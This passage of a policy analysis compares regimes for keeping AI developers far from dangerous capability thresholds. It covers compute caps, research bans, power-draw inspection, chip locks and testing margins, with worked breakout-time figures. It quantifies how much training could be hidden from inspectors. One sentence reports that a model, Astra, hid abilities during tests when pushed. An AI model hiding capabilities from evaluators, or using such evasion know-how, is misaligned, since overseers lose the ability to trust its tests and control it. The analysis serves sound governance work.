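The warning-time objection and the case for deterrence by sabotage both depend on how long a breakout would take. If it took a year and inspectors noticed within weeks, most of the objection would disappear and threats of sabotage would become more credible. If it took a day, neither inspection nor sabotage could help much. The argument that rivals could respond to a developer that cheated depends on how much breakout times differ between developers, and hardly at all on how long they are.

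The other arguments would hold however long breakout took. Developers would still want something in return for inspection, and their staff would still know how to train models. A stolen near-threshold model would be equally dangerous whether its developer needed a day or a year to cross the line, and the developer would still have a reason to lobby for a higher line. A regime that only lengthened breakout times would leave these problems in place.

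The arguments for accepting latency also justify less than a licensee might claim. A developer needs chips and a permitted model to serve customers, and safety researchers need access to strong models. Neither purpose requires a developer to keep checkpoints just below the limit if it neither sells nor studies them. Such checkpoints are closer to plutonium that no reactor is ready to use, and the case for tolerating them is much weaker than for the chips.

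## What rules could keep licensed developers further from the threshold?

A regulator could keep developers further from a prohibited threshold by limiting their models, chips, research, or ability to use any of these without someone else's consent. It could also choose a target breakout time first, then set the limits to achieve it.

### A floor under breakout time

Negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran chose a breakout time of about a year and derived limits on centrifuges and uranium from it. Some supporters of an AI pause want to copy this method. They would first define a gravely dangerous capability, such as doing AI research entirely without people or helping someone release a new deadly virus. Developers could then keep a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach that capability.

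Regulators could allow a developer a stronger model if it held fewer chips, or more chips if its model were weaker. They could also tighten the rule at short notice. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, regulators might order developers to delete the newest permitted model and go back to the one before it. If an outsider published the weights of a model above the threshold, regulators would lower the number of chips anyone could hold.

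The target of two to three years includes a margin in case the estimate is too long. Its supporters want governments to have at least one real year, and they would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. A threefold error is realistic. METR's readings for a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, differed by about a year and a half of progress. In 2025, Barnett and Scher listed about 400 open research questions, including how long an actor would need to reach a given capability from a given starting point.

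Breakout time also depends on who is breaking out. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources and expertise to a ladder. A gate that a small group cannot reach may be easy for a national laboratory, so a two-year minimum breakout time means little until regulators specify how many chips and which experts they assume the actor has.

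By its supporters' own estimates, the target is hard to meet now. Some of them think AI could fully automate AI research within one or two years, which is already below the floor. They would therefore destroy the weights of the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But developers could still start from the best freely downloadable models, which these supporters put six to eight months behind, so deletion would extend the breakout time to at most about 18 to 32 months. If open models trail by only four months, as other estimates suggest, the range is 16 to 28 months.

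Limits on chips would have to supply the rest. If, as Gan assumes, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, stretching 18 months to three years would mean cutting the chips available for research to a quarter. A developer that broke the rules could also move chips from serving customers to research. In Gan's baseline, a developer working at full speed puts half its compute into making models more capable. Switching over the other half would make it about 1.4 times as fast, shortening 18 months to about 13.

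A developer cannot easily prove that it has deleted a model, so a cautious regulator would have to assume that a cheater had kept a copy. The regulator would therefore have to measure breakout time from the best model anyone had ever trained, not the best model still allowed. Deletion would still protect against later theft and against competitors who train their own models on a stronger model's answers, but it would add little warning time if a determined state tried to break out.

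The rule also gives developers a reason to hide discoveries, since they could lose their best model if they report a better training method. Regulators could reduce this problem by paying compensation or by promising not to punish the developer that reports.

A breakout floor measures the right thing, but it would make a poor licence condition because developers could not tell whether they were complying. It is more useful for setting limits that developers can check.

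### Compute caps with limits on research

Under the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, anyone could carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Existing models could have at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

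Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and re-run some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Developers already train models with more compute than the cap allows. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a larger successor.

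The limit of 16 chips shows why a cap on compute also needs limits on research. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same chips could match the capability of that two-year run in eight months after one year, 81 days after two and 27 days after three. After three years, a group of chips too small to need monitoring could therefore train, in about a month, the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent.

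Inspectors could respond by monitoring ever smaller groups of chips, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try. They worry even more about sudden jumps, which would give no warning, and about methods unlike today's that need far less computation.

Their draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers spread training across unmonitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and place American and Chinese auditors in some organisations.

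The nearest precedent for a ban on AI research is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it. Such a ban would raise the same question in a much larger field.

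Enforcement is the weakest part. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and expect intelligence agencies to notice any large secret project, though they think a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. They also think agencies could probably find a hidden data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so a site that agencies might miss could break the cap within a month.

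Countries that refused to join might also overtake those that did. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft, replies that members would control nearly all advanced chips and could deny them to everyone else. Members could also ban imports of outsiders' AI services and punish their own citizens for helping outsiders. The team admits that research elsewhere could eventually cancel this advantage, but thinks it would take a country with few chips many years. That is plausible, because even if research brought a threefold gain each year, a country with a thousandth of the chips would need a little over six years to catch up, and longer if its researchers worked alone.

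The draft reduces latency less than its strictness suggests. Members would keep their chips, and 100,000 H100s in a monitored facility could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if everyone scrapped the chips and the plants that make them. They decided that the benefits of using the chips outweighed the extra time, so the draft relies on inspectors to detect a forbidden run and on governments to stop it.

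Some provisions would make a breakout take longer. The governing council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country builds up a reserve. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or have them permanently disabled. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such rule. The withdrawal rule would work only if the departing state obeyed it, and a state preparing to break out probably would not.

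### What inspectors can learn from power use

Any rule about chips depends on whether inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. One method is to measure a data centre's electricity use, which reveals little about the operator's secrets. Two studies tested this method in October 2026.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a way to detect disguised training runs. In long runs, the test caught most of them within a day. The best disguise still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93 per cent more compute to train the model equally well. A run that would take 29 days undisguised would therefore take about 56, so hiding a breakout also gives inspectors more time to find it.

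Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated the most computation an operator could hide without a power record ruling it out. In the worst case, it was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. Even a schedule that matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41 per cent. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under strict conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

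At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9 per cent is equivalent to 5,900 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would take about 16 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only five days to reach 10²⁴. These measurements could therefore help enforce a high cap at a large site, but not the cap in the draft agreement. A site that hid 41 per cent of its capacity would reach 10²⁶ in about ten weeks.

The cost of inspection also affects how long an agreement can last. In Gan's model, chip stocks grow during a pause, so both countries must pay for increasingly close monitoring. In his example, both gain from the agreement until about month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, they would gain until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worth making. If both also did extra safety research that the other could verify, the pause would last until about month 25.

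Gan examines a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035. None of his extensions lasts that long on its own. He assumes the costs and national payoffs, so the dates are illustrative, but they suggest that if chip stocks keep growing during a pause, inspection must become cheaper over time to sustain it.

### Tying chips and models to a use

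A milder rule would copy Japan's pledge to hold no plutonium without a purpose. Developers would register each group of chips and each stored model with an approved use, such as serving customers, testing safety or carrying out a licensed training run. They would have to sell or switch off any chips without an approved use and delete any models without one.

Inspectors would have to compare what a developer declared with what it did. Cloud companies already record how much computing capacity they provide to each customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits of this capacity, which it classes as novel and relatively invasive, and remote video inspections of data centres, which are better established. The paper aims to help enforce American export controls, and suggests that the same methods could later support international agreements. Audits of this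 kind would not find an undeclared copy of a model.

The rule would be most useful against models that a developer keeps but neither sells nor studies. It would require a decision about a checkpoint saved 1 per cent below a compute limit, or about the base model that OpenAI reportedly kept when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Such a rule would limit chips much less. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 H100s at the busiest time of day but only 70,000 on average. The regulator would have to approve all 100,000, or customers would lose service at busy times. The 30,000 chips that are idle on average could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and 10²⁶ in about three months, without interrupting any customer's service.

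A developer could also defeat the rule by stating a vague purpose. OpenAI could say it was keeping its base model for further training, just as Japan describes its plutonium in Britain as future fuel. Japan's version of the rule sets no deadline, and its stock has fallen only slowly.

Regulators could add a deadline, as Acton proposed for plutonium. His example of five years would be far too long for AI. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a given amount of compute would be 243 times as effective after five years. A more sensible deadline would be a few months, after which a developer would have to release the model, give it to an approved safety laboratory or delete it under supervision. Keeping an undeclared copy would then be a clear breach, whereas developers may now keep copies openly.

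### Shared custody

Regulators could allow the chips and models to exist but prevent any one party from using them alone. The strongest version is joint ownership, as in the 1946 plan for atomic energy or Belfield's joint AI project, but a host country could still seize the chips and models on its territory.

For chips, Scher and colleagues describe three ways to make such a seizure less useful. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that the chips work only with regular approval from several countries. Governments could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the equipment if its owner left the agreement.

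The locks are better designed than the switches because chips would stop when approval ran out, even if a country had cut off contact. But the locks would help only if approval ran out before a breakout could finish. With monthly approval, a developer could start a run on 100,000 H100s just after a renewal and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, before the chips locked. A lower compute cap could be reached sooner, so it would need much more frequent approval.

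The technology also isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist a capable state worried about being caught. They hope engineers could add controls to existing chips within one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

Shared custody is harder to arrange for models than for plutonium. A developer could encrypt a stored model and split the key among itself, its government and another country, so that any two of them would be needed to decrypt it. This would suit a shelved model, but it would not protect one that customers are using, because the chips must hold the decrypted weights in memory, where whoever controls the data centre might copy them.

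Shared control also creates new risks. A government might shut down a rival's chips during a trade dispute or a war, when hospitals and armies could depend on them. Approval could also become deadlocked, because Scher and colleagues' draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to agree to each monitored run, so either country could block the other's research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 countries that made most decisions by majority, and it treated a run as approved if the agency had not answered within 30 days. Automatic approval prevents deadlock, but an understaffed agency might then let dangerous runs proceed without review.

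### A margin below the line

Regulators could also set the legal limit well below the level they consider dangerous and have testers examine each model at fixed points during training. Developers would pause training at each point until the model passed. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that a compute threshold needs a substantial margin because capability tests are imprecise. They would use broad tests to adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before.

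With 100,000 H100s, a run to 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days. If testers examined the model each time its training compute doubled, the last gap between tests would be half the run, or about two weeks. Testing at ten equal steps would shorten the gap to about three days, but if training paused for three days at each test, the run would take about twice as long.

An example shows how long a fixed margin lasts. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and the licence caps runs at 10²⁶. A cheat with 100,000 H100s could start from a finished model at the cap, so:

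breakout time = (compute needed − cap) ÷ fleet speed

The fleet performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the remaining 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 260 days. Suppose also that inspectors need 10 days to detect the run and governments need another 50 to decide and act. The regime then works as long as a breakout takes more than 60 days.

The next scenarios assume that training methods improve. The threefold rate is the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and the sixfold rate represents faster research.

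| Time since the licence began | Breakout time, methods three times better each year | Breakout time, methods six times better each year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 260 days | 260 days |
| 6 months | 138 days | 89 days |
| 1 year | 68 days | 19 days |
| 18 months | 27 days | None |
| 2 years | 3 days | None |

The regime fails after about 13 months at the threefold rate and eight at the sixfold rate. "None" means that a run within the cap already produces the dangerous capability, so a developer could reach it without breaking any rule. This happens after about 25 months at the threefold rate and 15 at the sixfold rate.

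Faster detection and response would help, but only for a time. If together they took two days instead of 60, the regime would last about 24 months at the threefold rate, ending just before the cap itself became useless. If the developer's chips also doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the original 60-day regime would fail in under seven months.

Lowering the cap as methods improve would keep lawful models below the dangerous capability, but it would hardly lengthen a breakout. If the cap always stayed at a tenth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model, the 60-day regime would last about 16 months instead of 13, because a cheating developer could still train such a model from scratch in less and less time. To keep the original breakout time, regulators would have to cut the developer's chips by two-thirds each year or stop the methods from improving. This is a stronger argument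 for research limits than the difficulty of finding small groups of chips.

The cap still needs lowering. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the agency's director could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the older, weaker cap would return after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted the change. A cap that fell automatically by about 9 per cent a month, unless both countries agreed to hold it steady, would match a threefold yearly gain and make the stricter limit the default.

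A tenfold margin may also be too small to keep dangerous capability out of lawful models. Suppose tests can be wrong by a factor of two, compute doubles between tests, and methods improve threefold before the next yearly review. Suppose also that users who make ten times as many attempts at a problem get the equivalent of five times as much training, as on the mathematics benchmark discussed earlier. Multiplying these four factors gives a margin of 60. At the much larger run-time multiples discussed there, the last factor could be 100 and the margin 1,200.

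These factors need not all reach their worst value together, so 1,200 is probably too high. But run-time computation accounts for most of the uncertainty in this calculation. Testers would have to use the best tools available and give models much more run-time computation than ordinary customers use, or the margin would have to be so wide that it forbade many harmless models.

Tests at fixed steps also miss abilities that a model hides, and Astra could hide abilities when OpenAI pushed it to. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a failure. Developers would train up to the lower limit, which would be acceptable as long as regulators did not then raise it.

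### How the designs compare

| Design | What it limits | What inspectors must verify | Cost to lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor under breakout time | Models, chips and methods together | All three, plus an estimate of how long a breakout would take | High, if developers must delete models that people use |
| Compute cap with research limits | Size of training runs and progress in methods | Where nearly all chips are, what they are doing, and what thousands of researchers are working on | High, since it stops larger models and closes areas of research |
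| Stock tied to use | Idle chips and shelved models | Declared purposes and actual customer demand | Low, apart from the paperwork and audits |
| Shared custody | The ability to act alone | Locks on chips, control of keys and access to data centres | Moderate, with a risk that a rival cuts off services |
| Margin with tests | Strength of permitted models | Compute used and test results at each step | Rises with the width of the margin and the number of tests |

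The rules that burden lawful users least also do least to lengthen a breakout. Limiting developers' stock of models to those they have a use for would remove some shelved models, but would leave the chips that serve customers. If the cap is a tenth of the threshold, a developer who cheats from the cap already has to do 90 per cent as much work as one starting from nothing, so lowering the cap further would add little time. Longer breakouts require fewer chips, slower research, or chips that a developer cannot quickly switch to training.

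Slower connections between chips might achieve the last of these with modest drawbacks. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links than serving customers does, and Scher and colleagues would let inspectors restrict the links. A developer that wanted to cheat would then have to rewire its data centre before starting a large run, which takes time and is easier to see than a software change.

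Reinforcement learning weakens this option, because most of the chips in such a run may be doing inference, as in the Beam campaign. A developer could still do that inference on customer-serving chips with slow links, and would need fast links only for the rest of the run.
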